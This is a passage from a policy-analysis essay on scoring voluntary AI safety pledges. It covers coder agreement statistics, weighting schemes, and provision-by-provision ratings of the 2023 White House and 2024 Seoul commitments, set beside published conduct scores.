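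The number of days of testing before release is easier to understand, and an outside tester could confirm it. But two people testing for 30 days do 60 days of work, while twenty people testing for 10 days do 200. Counting person-days would correct this, though it would still treat a skilled tester with full access like a novice using the public version. If companies were judged by the number of days, they could also score well by running long, undemanding tests.

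Days of delay might better measure how much a promise demands of a company. Companies compete to release models first, so a promise that holds back every launch by a month clearly demands a lot. But delays can't simply be added together like tonnes of emissions. If outside testing takes 14 days and a security review takes 7, a company that runs them at the same time loses 14 days, not 21. Outsiders also rarely know when a model would have been ready without the promise.

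Tonnes have their own problems when analysts apply them to individual companies. The NewClimate Institute points out that a company's figures for emissions by its suppliers and customers may not be comparable from year to year as its business changes. A cap on tonnes can also be unfair to a newcomer whose own emissions rise as it replaces dirtier competitors. The institute proposes adding targets that fit each sector's transition. Coders could likewise use a different measure for each kind of AI promise:

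| Promise | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Testers' working days before release | Ignores skill and access |
| Safety research | Chip-hours spent on published projects | Ignores whether the research is useful |
| Public reporting | Days between release and report | Ignores the quality of the report |
| Protecting model weights | Security level that an independent inspector confirms | A rank, so nobody can add it up |

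Outsiders can already calculate the measure for public reporting. Coders could compare Google's 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the figure for its next release or a competitor's. The other three measures would require companies to disclose more or admit inspectors.

Nobody can convert one of these measures into another. To compare days of testing with chip-hours of research, analysts would have to know how much each reduces the risk. They can convert between greenhouse gases using factors from physics and chemistry. They can express every kind of promise in money, as in the formula for effective cost, but that measures only what a company gives up.

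## From five scores to one rating: coders, weights and error

Coders can score AI promises on the five scales without a common unit like the tonne. But two careful coders may score the same sentence differently, and anyone who wants a single rating has to decide how to combine the five scores.

### How to code a pledge

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the text into provisions. Two promises count as separate provisions if a company could keep one and break the other.
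2. Write the scoring rules before scoring begins, and try them out on a different text.
3. Have at least two coders score every provision independently, quoting the words on which each score rests.
4. Settle the disagreements, but keep the original scores.
5. Publish the rules, the quotations, and the scores from before and after the discussion.

Even the first step, dividing commitments into indicators, involves judgment. The seventh White House commitment lists five activities. Wang and colleagues turned the first four into indicators and left out the fifth, working proactively to manage the risks of AI. A coder who treated the list as one provision would count it once instead of four times.

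Wang and colleagues also refined their criteria as they came across disagreements. This improves the criteria, but scorers then have to recheck their earliest scores, or they will judge the first companies by different criteria from the last. Trying out the criteria on another text first reduces the problem.

Dür, Baccini and Elsig (2014), in *The design of international trade agreements*, had two people code each treaty independently and a referee resolve their differences. Wang's whole team discussed every disputed score. A referee is quicker and probably more consistent. A discussion can produce a reading that neither coder had considered, but the most stubborn person may get their way. With both methods, the final scores don't show where coders disagreed, which is good evidence of which provisions are vague. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of their disagreements.

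One coder produced the scorecards in the following sections, so there is no agreement rate, but readers can score the quoted wording themselves and compare.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Two of Wang's co-authors each scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, or 480 items. They gave the same score on 363 items (75.6 percent), which the paper describes as substantial agreement, though two people who guessed would also agree on many items.

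The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes, gives an example with 100 cases. Two observers each answer "yes" to 20 cases, but only ten of those cases are the same, so they agree on 80% of the total. A third observer, who answers "no" every time without judging the cases, also agrees with the first on 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

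kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In the York example, it is 0.37 for the first two observers and 0 for the one who always answers "no".

To calculate kappa for Wang's scorers, one needs to know how often each of them awarded a point. The paper gives only the final average, about 53 percent, so the calculation here assumes that both scorers awarded points at that rate. By chance, they would both award a point on 28 percent of items (0.53 × 0.53) and both withhold it on 22 percent (0.47 × 0.47). Chance agreement is therefore about 50 percent, and

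kappa = (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The scorers agreed on 75.6 percent of scores, but that is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, a kappa of about 0.5. If discussion changed only the disputed scores, every pair of individual rates consistent with the published figures gives a kappa between about 0.46 and 0.54, so the estimate depends little on the rates assumed for the scorers.

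Whether 0.51 is good enough depends partly on convention. The York notes use a common set of labels in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, in a discussion of laboratory testing, describes a stricter set by McHugh in which 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak". The York notes warn that such labels are only a guide, because the level of agreement needed depends on what people will use the scores for. Scoring errors matter less for an average across 16 companies, where they may partly cancel out, than for a close ranking. Anthropic, for example, finished one point ahead of Google, and the scorers initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators for an average company.

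Dür and colleagues report a kappa above 0.75 for nearly all their items, but their coders had easier questions, such as whether a treaty mentions trade in services. Deciding whether a company "advances privacy" takes much more judgment.

AI pledges contain few provisions, so estimates of agreement between their coders are imprecise. With 480 items, the York notes' formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.59 for Wang's kappa, treating the items as independent. If coders achieved the same result on a pledge with 30 provisions, the interval would be 0.20 to 0.82, which ranges from poor to very good agreement.

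The scales have four ordered scores, and ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 3 as no worse than one between 2 and 3. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. In another York example, a doctor and a health visitor rated the health of 366 people from poor to excellent. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 when the penalty grew in proportion to the gap between ratings, and 0.35 when it grew with the square of the gap. Coders should therefore choose the weights before they see the scores, so that they can't pick whichever figure looks best.

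### When almost everything scores 0

When most items belong in one category, as they will on the delegation scale, kappa can be low even if coders mostly agree. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether each trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities, and nearly all had assigned them to individuals. The evaluators' observed agreement was 84 percent, but kappa was 0.04.

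Suppose two coders score 50 provisions for delegation. Both give a 0 to the same 46. Each gives a 1 to two of the remaining four, but they choose different ones. They agree on 92 percent of the provisions, but chance alone would produce slightly more agreement than that because both almost always answer 0, so kappa is just below zero.

Zec and colleagues recommend always using another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 was 0.88 for the clinical trials and would be about 0.9 for the 50 provisions, which is too generous to the two coders. They agreed that delegation is rare, but whenever one of them found some, the other did not. Their coding therefore doesn't reliably show which provisions give power to outsiders, and kappa reflects this better than AC1 does.

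Neither number is adequate alone. Coders should also report how many provisions at least one of them scored above 0, and how many of those they agreed on. In the example, they agreed on none of the four.

Two coders can agree perfectly and still give the wrong scores, because they may share a mistaken belief about what companies did before a pledge. Dür and colleagues compared their data with independent datasets, but no published study appears to have scored both the White House and Seoul pledges on these five scales.

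### Two provisions and several rankings

Suppose the coders have settled their scores for two invented provisions. In provision A, a company promises to mark every image its models make in a way that anyone can detect with a free public tool. In provision B, it promises to stop training any model that could give "serious help" to someone making a biological weapon.

| Provision | Precision | Obligation | Delegation | Verifiability | Effective cost |
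|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, marking images | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B, stopping training | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With equal weights, A leads B by 8 to 7. Doubling the weight on effective cost puts B ahead by 10 to 9, although the wording of both promises is unchanged. The two tie when effective cost has one and a half times the weight of each other scale. A's lead under equal weights also depends on the coder, because a second coder who gave A a 1 for precision would produce a tie.

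Weighting the scales equally is itself a judgment that a point on one is worth the same as a point on any other. Adding a deadline to a promise can raise its precision from 2 to 3 at almost no expense, whereas raising effective cost from 2 to 3 means going from substantial spending to the possible loss of a leading model. A company that wanted a better total would therefore add the deadline.

Adding the scores also lets strong ones make up for a fatal weakness. Suppose a company already sends a report on every model to a named outside examiner and publishes the examiner's findings. A promise to keep doing so could score 3, 2, 2, 3 and 0. Its total of 10 would be higher than those of both A and B, although the promise adds nothing to the company's plans.

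The scales also overlap, since weak obligation tends to lower effective cost and vague wording tends to lower verifiability. Adding the scores therefore counts some weaknesses twice.

Another method is to rate each provision by its lowest score, on the theory that a promise is only as good as its weakest part. This stops a precise deadline from compensating for an empty promise. But A and B would both get 0 for lack of delegation, like almost every other voluntary promise. If coders left delegation out, both would get 1, and the rating would still not distinguish marking images from stopping a training run.

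Abbott and colleagues had the same difficulty with only three scales. Their ranking of legal arrangements gives precision the least weight, so it places an official who mediates disputes over national minorities above the Helsinki Final Act. They concede that the opposite order would also be reasonable.

### The depth index for trade agreements

Dür and colleagues had far more data. They coded 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009 and measured depth in two main ways. The simpler is an index from 0 to 7. An agreement gets one point if it aims to remove nearly all tariffs, and one for a substantive provision in each of six other areas: services, investment, standards, public procurement, competition and intellectual property. For example, a promise to treat foreign service providers like domestic ones counts as substantive, but a stated wish to open services markets does not.

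The index clearly separates agreements. All thirteen agreements with the maximum score date from 2000 or later, but two that Venezuela signed in 2008 score 0. Dür and colleagues warn that simply adding up the points may exaggerate the depth of far-reaching agreements, because provisions tend to come in groups. An agreement that covers investment usually covers services too, so the second point may add little information.

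Psychologists use latent-trait models to infer intelligence, which can't be observed directly, from patterns of test answers. Dür and colleagues' other measure uses this kind of model to infer an agreement's depth from 48 yes-or-no items. The model lets some items count more than others without the researchers choosing weights by hand. Its results had a correlation of 0.90 with the simple index, so the choice of method made little difference.

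They could also test whether the index was useful. In one of their stricter models, deep agreements raised trade between members by about 45 percent after fifteen years or more, and shallow ones by 13 percent. Trade was also 24 percent higher in the five years before countries signed a deep agreement. Exporters may have been preparing for it, or countries may have signed with partners whose trade was already growing. The same uncertainty affects baselines for AI pledges.

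Dür and colleagues adopt Downs's definition of depth as departure from a baseline, but their index does not measure that departure. Two countries that already let each other's firms compete for public contracts would still earn the procurement point by writing that practice into a treaty. A VoxEU article on the data describes depth more accurately, as the degree to which an agreement "promises to liberalise markets".

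A latent-trait model would suit the five scales badly because it assumes that all the items reflect one underlying quality, whereas the scales are meant to measure different ones. The two AI pledges also have too few provisions to support such a model. Its weights would depend on the correlations among the scores, so they could shift whenever coders added another pledge. If nearly every provision scored 0 for delegation, that scale would add almost no information.

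### Why a profile is safer

Trade researchers score some qualities separately. Dür and colleagues left escape clauses and enforcement out of their depth measures, and DESTA, the website for their dataset, publishes separate indexes for depth, flexibility and the strength of dispute settlement. Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015), in *The politics of trade agreement design*, found that deeper agreements also tend to be more flexible. A combined score that rewarded depth and penalized escape clauses would therefore move deep agreements' scores toward the middle.

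A profile lists all five scores in order, so A is 2-2-0-3-1 and B is 1-2-0-1-3. Readers who care most about whether outsiders can check a promise can prefer A, and those who care most about depth can prefer B. Some provisions can be ranked without weights. One with the profile 1-1-0-2-1 ranks below A because it scores lower on three scales and higher on none. It cannot be ranked against B without weights, because it is easier to verify but costs less.

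The best argument for a single number is that people notice it. Wang and colleagues cite a study, based on interviews with companies and civil society groups, which found that an index rating technology companies on users' rights gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. Five scores for each of several dozen provisions would be hard to turn into a headline. A publisher who needs one number should print the profile beside it, state the weights, and say whether doubling the weight on cost changes the order, as it does for A and B.

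### A range for effective cost

Effective cost needs a range because the same promise can cost signatories very different amounts. For promise A, a coder would write 1 (0–2), where 1 is the score for a typical leading developer and 0–2 is the range across signatories. The score is 0 for companies that make no image models and 2 for startups that would find the work a substantial expense.

An average would be misleading here. Suppose 16 companies sign promise B. Five are building models that could plausibly trigger it, so it scores 3 for each of them. The other eleven are far from that level, so it scores 0 for them. The average is just under 1, which on the scale means a small addition to existing work, and that is not true of any of the 16. Writing 3 (0–3) and naming the five companies is more informative.

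Coders should record this range separately from any range caused by uncertainty about the baseline. If one company scores 2 measured against the status quo and 0 measured against the trend, better records could show which score is right. They would not narrow the range for promise B, because the eleven companies would in fact give up nothing.

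## The 2023 White House commitments, provision by provision

Most of the eight White House commitments contain several provisions. The one on model weights, for example, asks companies to limit who can access the weights, run an insider-threat program and store the weights securely, and a company could do any of these without the others. Counting each such action separately would give about 30 provisions, which is the number of indicators Wang and colleagues use.

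The table scores the provision in each commitment that names the most specific conduct, so it shows the pledge at its best. One coder assigned the scores using the White House text of July 2023. Each score appears beside the wording it is based on. A range in brackets shows how much the cost varies among signatories.

| Commitment | Precision | Obligation | Delegation | Verifiability | Effective cost |
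|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team new models | 2: "for all major public releases" | 2: "will ensure" | 1: "independent domain experts" | 1: a "red-teaming regime" inside the company | 1 (0–1): "drawing on" outside experts |
| 2. Share information | 2: "establish or join a forum" | 2: "commit to establish or join" | 1: "shared standards" | 2: "a forum", whose members are public | 1 (0–1): "join" |
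| 3. Protect model weights | 2: "insider threat detection program" | 2: "will treat" | 0: no outsider has a role | 1: "limiting access", which only staff can see | 0 (0–1): "core intellectual property" |
| 4. Reward reports of flaws | 2: "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | 2: "commit to establishing" | 0: no outsider has a role | 2: "bounty systems" open to outsiders | 1 (0–1): "existing bug bounty programs" |
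| 5. Label audio and images | 2: "tools or APIs" | 2: "will also develop" | 0: no outsider has a role | 3: "enable users to understand" | 1 (0–2): "robust mechanisms" |
| 6. Report on models | 2: "all new significant model public releases" | 2: "commit to publish" | 0: no outsider has a role | 2: "reports" | 1 (0–1): "results of adversarial testing" |
| 7. Research societal risks | 0: "advancing privacy" | 1: "commit generally" | 0: no outsider has a role | 0: "advancing privacy" | 0: "commit generally" |
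| 8. Address major challenges | 1: "support research and development" | 2: "agree to support" | 0: no outsider has a role | 1: "support" | 0: "develop and deploy" |

### No deadlines, and nothing that stops a release

No provision scores 3 for precision, because none has a deadline. A company with no bounty program two years after signing could say it was still setting one up. No provision scores above 1 for delegation, because outsiders can advise a company or join it in a forum but cannot rule on its conduct.

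Effective cost also stays at 0 or 1 for a typical leading developer, because no provision requires a company to hold back a model, regardless of its test results.

According to the preamble, companies "have a duty" to release only safe products. This is a principle behind the commitments and not one of the eight. It would be far more demanding as a commitment, since a company would have to hold back any model it could not make safe.

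The headings can also be weaker or stronger than the text below them. The heading of the second commitment only asks companies to "work toward" sharing information, which would score 0 for obligation, but the paragraph below it contains a firm promise to set up or join a forum. The heading of the seventh, "Prioritize research on societal risks", implies putting that research ahead of something else, but in the paragraph companies only "commit generally" to a list of aims.

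The commitments have no procedure for amendment or withdrawal. Companies "intend" to keep them until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but the text does not specify which country's regulations or who decides whether they qualify. A signatory could argue that California's SB-53 has already released it from part of the pledge.

### Protecting what companies already protect

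The commitment on weights scores 0 for effective cost because companies already had strong reasons to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", as they promise to do. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars and that the result had huge commercial value (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

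The standard for the insider-threat program is the protection a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". A company that guards its trade secrets carelessly can therefore guard its model weights just as carelessly and still meet the commitment.

A company may also have less interest than the public in preventing the theft of its model weights. Suppose a theft would cost a company $100 million in lost sales and do $1 billion of damage to other people. A company that considered only its sales would spend too little on prevention, and the commitment would not make it spend more, because the standard is the weights' value to the company.

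The score could be 1 for some signatories. Bill Drexel, also of CNAS, warned that newer laboratories might not fully recognize how determined Chinese efforts to steal their models would be. A young company without an insider-threat program would have had to create one.

The promise covers only unreleased weights, and nothing in the commitments restricts publishing them, so a company could protect a model's weights from theft for months and then publish them without breaking its promise. The announcement mentioned releasing weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which Paul Scharre of CNAS called "a gaping hole". Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model that same week, and a version without the safeguards appeared online within a day.

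### A cheap promise that is easy to check

The bounty commitment has the profile 2-2-0-2-1. Companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Anyone can look up whether a company has done so. Adding AI systems to an existing program is a small expense.

The commitment falls short of a 3 for precision because it has no date and sets no standard for payment or coverage. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety work, told Transformer that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". He said the programs of Google, Microsoft and Meta met the commitment on paper while excluding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

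Observers can disagree even about a single company. According to Transformer's mid-2024 article, OpenAI's bounty program excluded issues with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks, saying it had expanded the program to include them. A later change at OpenAI is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the OpenAI document they cite dates from 2023. Readers can settle this dispute themselves, because a bounty program has to publish its rules to attract participants.

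Anthropic also received full marks, although its bounty program was invitation-only. It later lost a point in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index because the criterion there was a public program. The White House text does not require bounties to be open to everyone, so both scores are reasonable.

### Labels and reports

The labeling commitment is the only one in the table that scores 3. Companies promise tools that determine whether their own systems made a particular image or recording, and the stated purpose is to help users. If users can run the tool, they can test it themselves. A company that built the tool but did not release it would score 2, and the wording does not clearly forbid this.

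The promise is narrower than it looks:

- It applies only to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", and no date says when that must happen. A company that never finishes its watermark never has to use it.
- It leaves out content that people can easily tell from reality, and the default voices of AI assistants.
- It leaves out text. Caleb Withers of CNAS called this a missed opportunity, since the most powerful systems mostly produced text. He added that people who want to avoid detection can usually defeat a watermark by editing the image or paraphrasing the text.

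The reporting commitment scores 2 for obligation because companies commit to publish a report on each significant release. The wording on the reports' contents is weaker. They "should include" safety evaluations, but results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Each company judges what is responsible, so that part would score 1. The exception is sensible for findings that could help someone build a weapon, but it also lets a company leave out the results the public would most want to see.

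### Promises that are hard to break

The seventh commitment scores lowest in the table, with a profile of 0-1-0-0-0. One item on its list, "advancing AI safety research", sets no amount, so one published paper would be enough to meet it, though a coder might give it a 1 for precision because research is at least a kind of action.

The eighth commitment is slightly more specific and costs just as little to meet. Companies agree to support the development of frontier systems that can help with problems such as climate change and cancer. Selling a model to a hospital would count, and AI companies want to do that anyway. The commitment also covers training for students and workers and "helping citizens understand" the technology. Those promises might cost a small company something, but a large one could meet them from its existing marketing and charity budgets.

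### Which models the pledge covers

The July text applies the commitments on red-teaming, weights, bounties, labels and reports only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as models that a new one would have to surpass.

"Current" could mean current in July 2023 or on the day a company releases its new model. Fist read the clause as exempting any system no more capable than GPT-4. If that threshold stayed fixed, more models would come into scope every year, but if it rose with the industry, only a company that took the lead would have a model in scope. The White House's September text uses a different threshold, the "most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

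Suppose four companies each release a model in 2025, and all but the last beat everything available in July 2023:

| New model | July text, bar fixed in 2023 | July text, bar rises with the industry | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best in the world | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The company's best, but behind a rival's | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A cheaper model, weaker than the company's best | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
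| A specialized tool for designing molecules | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The September wording extended the commitments to companies that trail the leader. But companies often release cheaper versions of their strongest models, and the wording exempts these even if many people use them and they are more capable than any model that existed when the companies signed.

No version covers specialized tools, because each applies only to models that are more powerful "overall". Withers pointed out that researchers had once used an AI drug-discovery tool to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool may be more dangerous than a chatbot in one respect without being more capable in general. Fist thought voluntary commitments for narrow systems would be nearly impossible to get, since so many more organizations can build them.

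The clause also limits the promise to protect model weights. That promise applied only to models more powerful than the frontier, and in July 2023 GPT-4 was the frontier, so OpenAI's promise did not cover its most valuable weights.

The September text also added qualifiers. Companies now commit to giving attention to the five listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This makes sense for a company such as Adobe, whose main model generates images and is unlikely to copy itself to another computer. But the company decides what is relevant, so the score for obligation falls from 2 to 1. Another qualifier makes information sharing subject to "contractual obligations". Because companies choose their contracts, a company could agree to confidentiality terms and then cite them as a reason not to share. The September text does not say whether it replaced the July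 text for the first seven signatories.

### How Wang and colleagues scored conduct

To study what the signatories did, Wang and colleagues gathered each company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies. They then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, the same question about every company and indicator, and read the documents it linked to. They counted only what the companies had published, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score.

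Each company's score was based mainly on a single flagship model or system as of December 31, 2024. For Microsoft this was Phi-4, a small model that was clearly not the industry's most powerful, and for Palantir it was a software platform. Under a strict reading of the scope clause, several companies would have had little to score.

Each indicator quotes the pledge, but its scoring criteria require more than the pledge does. To earn the point for addressing major challenges, a company must contribute more than money and act for public benefit rather than profit. Amazon did not earn it because its drug development services were commercial, although the pledge does not exclude commercial work. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues found that it covered AI's capabilities and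 not its nature, limitations and impact. Nobody could have scored the indicators without rules like these, but the rules also hold companies to requirements they never accepted.

The red-teaming indicator has a similar problem. It applies the July wording, which lists five risks and allows no exceptions, to all 16 companies. But the eight that joined in September signed a version that lets them skip irrelevant risks. None of the eight earned the point, and some might fairly argue that they had not committed to covering all five risks.

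The companies' average score was 53.3 percent and the median was 50. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, met four, or 13.3 percent. The average varies slightly between versions of the paper, with 52 percent on the journal's web page and 54 in the abstract of the published version.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, who averaged 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent for the other ten. Membership helped with two indicators, on sharing information with other companies and on belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those indicators are worth two of the 30 points, which is less than 7 percentage points and about a fifth of the gap. The members are also among the largest developers, with more tests to run and more staff to write about them.

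### Two figures for weight security

Wang and colleagues report two averages for the commitment on weights, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. The scores they released show that the difference comes from Palantir. The 16 companies could earn up to 48 points, one for each of three indicators per company. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned eight points in total, or 16.7 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave Palantir all three points because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. This raises the total to 11 points, or 22.9 percent.

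The text, however, lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points and states that no company received full marks. Both statements are correct only if Palantir did not pass automatically. Excluding Palantir gives eight points out of 45, or 17.8 percent. The lower figure is the better description because the extra points come from Palantir having nothing to protect, not from protecting its weights well.

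The automatic pass was also applied inconsistently. Scale AI mainly supplies services to other developers, and its flagship was also a system rather than a model, but it received three zeros. Wang and colleagues recognize the underlying problem, which is that companies in very different businesses made the same commitments. They recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its place in the supply chain, as in a 2024 White House pledge on sexual images that gave Meta and Microsoft different duties.

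Scale AI's total contains a smaller error. The company has a point for sharing information with other companies in the summary table but not in the detailed entry, so its score appears as both 40 and 36.7 percent. Removing that point and Palantir's three would lower the overall average from 53.3 to 52.5 percent without changing any of the paper's main findings.

Automatic passes matter more for labeling, where the average was 92.2 percent. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and automatically received all four points. The other eight averaged about 84 percent, still the highest for any commitment. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the industry group that develops a common labeling standard, so they may well have supported labeling before the pledge.

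### Conduct scores beside depth scores

The table below sets the average conduct score for each commitment beside its profile, in the order precision, obligation, delegation, verifiability and effective cost.

| Commitment | Profile | Average conduct score |
|---|---|---|
| Label audio and images | 2-2-0-3-1 | 92% |
| Report on models | 2-2-0-2-1 | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 0-1-0-0-0 | 55% |
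| Share information | 2-2-1-2-1 | 53% |
| Red-team new models | 2-2-1-1-1 | 35% |
| Address major challenges | 1-2-0-1-0 | 35% |
| Reward reports of flaws | 2-2-0-2-1 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 2-2-0-1-0 | 17% or 23% |

The two sets of scores do not rise and fall together. Reporting and bounties have the same profile, but companies scored almost twice as high on reporting. The average for researching societal risks is 55 percent, even though that promise is almost impossible to break. Anthropic received no point for advancing privacy because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had, and only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. Those zeros come from the scoring criteria and from gaps in what companies publish.

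A zero is harder to interpret when a commitment is hard to verify. The commitment on weights scores 1 for verifiability because outsiders know only what companies tell them, and the companies promised to protect their weights, not to describe how. A zero there may mean that a company has poor security or that it has said nothing. Zeros on red-teaming are similarly ambiguous. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point because nothing showed that they covered the required risks.

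Bounties score 2, and a company's zero is much better evidence here. Outsiders must know about a program to take part, so a company that has not published one almost certainly has none. But the average of 34 percent is too low, because Wang and colleagues scored setting up a new program and adding AI to an existing one as separate indicators, while the pledge lets companies choose between them. Amazon, Google and Meta did one of the two and received half marks, though they had kept the pledge in full. If either is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept it, including all seven July signatories but only Adobe among those that joined later.

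A high score is hard to interpret without knowing how much a promise required beyond what companies would have done anyway. All 16 companies earned the point for describing capabilities, and 15 earned the point for listing prohibited uses, a list their lawyers would insist on anyway. Only five published evaluations of severe risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Because the same companies were writing about the same models, the difference suggests which parts of the reporting promise went beyond ordinary business, though it isn't proof because the criteria were stricter for safety. For example, Nvidia published safety results but received no point for them because none concerned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

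Even a well-founded point doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. OpenAI, for example, earned all three points for red-teaming, but it was doing most of that work before it signed.

Companies' own accounts do not settle these questions either. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty program without saying whether the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better with a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page gives only Anthropic's view, but readers can easily check it against the wording of the commitments.

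### Scoring since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise with evidence from after 2024. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, asked Amazon in December 2024 for a statement on its progress toward the White House commitments and a separate accord on elections. The request was for a report on all the signatories. A statement from a press office is weaker evidence than the documents that Wang and colleagues required.

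*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the White House and Seoul pledges, together with other voluntary commitments, on institutional design rather than conduct. It rates them "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. Its main criticisms are that laboratories write the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests, and that officials negotiated the White House text without public deliberation. These criticisms concern how the pledge came about, and a pledge could address all of them while still requiring very little of its signatories.

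Most of the newer scoring, such as that by Stelling and colleagues, concerns companies' safety frameworks, but one method from that research would also help with the White House text. *Silent Revision* counts a sentence as a commitment only if the company is its grammatical subject and the verb expresses a commitment or a current practice. By that rule, the line that a forum "can facilitate the sharing of information" about risks is not a commitment, because its subject is the forum and "can facilitate" expresses only a possibility. Wang and colleagues made it one of their 30 indicators. Seven companies earned the point, and the other nine lost it for something they had not promised to do.

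## The 2024 Seoul commitments, provision by provision

At Seoul, companies mostly promised to write and publish plans. Paragraphs II, III and IV begin with "set out" or "articulate", and a company can meet much of them by writing a good document. The main promises about conduct are to assess risks before deploying a model (paragraph I) and, in extreme cases, not to build or release it (paragraph IV).

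The table scores the eight paragraphs, the deadline for publishing a safety framework, and the opening list of best practices. As in the White House table, each row covers the provision that names the most specific conduct. Quotations come from AGORA's copy of the text.

| Provision | Precision | Obligation | Delegation | Verifiability | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | 3: "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" | 2: "undertake" | 0: no outsider has a role | 2: "publishing a safety framework" | 1 (0–1): "focused on severe risks" |
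| Follow best practices | 2: "publicly report model or system capabilities" | 2: "affirm their commitment to implement" | 0: no outsider has a role | 2: "publicly report" | 0 (0–1): "current best practices" |
| I. Assess risks | 2: "before deploying that model or system" | 2: "will" | 1: "independent third-party evaluators" | 1: "assess the risks", inside the company | 0 (0–1): "assess the risks" |
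| II. Set thresholds | 2: "set out thresholds" | 2: "will" | 1: "input from trusted actors" | 2: "specific examples of situations" | 1 (0–1): "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" |
| III. Plan safeguards | 1: "articulate how" | 2: "will" | 0: no outsider has a role | 2: "articulate" | 1 (0–1): "articulate" |
| IV. Halt if necessary | 2: "not to develop or deploy" | 1: "only if they assess" | 0: no outsider has a role | 1: "residual risks", which the company estimates | 1 (0–2): "if mitigations cannot be applied" |
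| V. Keep investing | 1: "continually invest" | 2: "will" | 0: no outsider has a role | 1: "invest" | 0: "continually invest" |
| VI. Assign responsibility | 1: "sufficient resources" | 2: "will" | 0: "internal accountability" | 1: "assigning roles" | 0 (0–1): "adhere" |
| VII. Be transparent | 1: "public transparency" | 1: "except insofar as" | 1: "home governments" | 2: "public" | 1 (0–1): "on the implementation" |
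| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | 2: "explain how, if at all" | 2: "will" | 0: "if at all" | 2: "explain" | 1 (0–1): "explain" |

The publication deadline is the only provision in either pledge that scores 3 for precision. It fell on February 10, 2025, according to The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit. Paragraphs II to IV list what a framework should contain, including thresholds, the reasons for choosing them, and the steps a company will take when a model crosses one. Companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks", so readers can tell that IBM's summary of its existing governance practices does not qualify.

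No provision scores above 1 for delegation. Companies choose the "trusted actors" who advise them on thresholds. The text also mentions "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where companies are headquartered. Britain and South Korea brokered the pledge, but they have no particular role in it except as home governments, as South Korea is for Naver and Samsung.

Paragraph VI commits companies to "adhere to" paragraphs I to V. It adds a commitment to assign roles and "sufficient resources", but each company decides how much is sufficient.

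### Best practices that companies already followed

The opening list takes over the White House headings but mostly leaves out the more specific paragraphs below them.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Seoul list, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | "for all major public releases", with five risk areas | "for severe and novel threats" |
| Sharing information | "establish or join a forum" | "work toward information sharing" |
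| Finding flaws | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | "incentivize third-party discovery" |
| Public reports | "all new significant model public releases" | "publicly report model or system capabilities" |

The change matters most for information sharing, where the Seoul list omits the earlier firm promise to join a forum. The list therefore adds almost nothing for the ten companies that signed both pledges.

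Calling these practices "current" also implies that the leading companies already followed them, so the list scores 0 for effective cost. The UK government's announcement similarly acknowledged that some companies already had safety frameworks, saying that companies would publish them "where they have not done so already". In the same announcement, Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the pledge as a way to spread practices like the framework that OpenAI had adopted the year before. That benefit would come mostly from changes at other companies.

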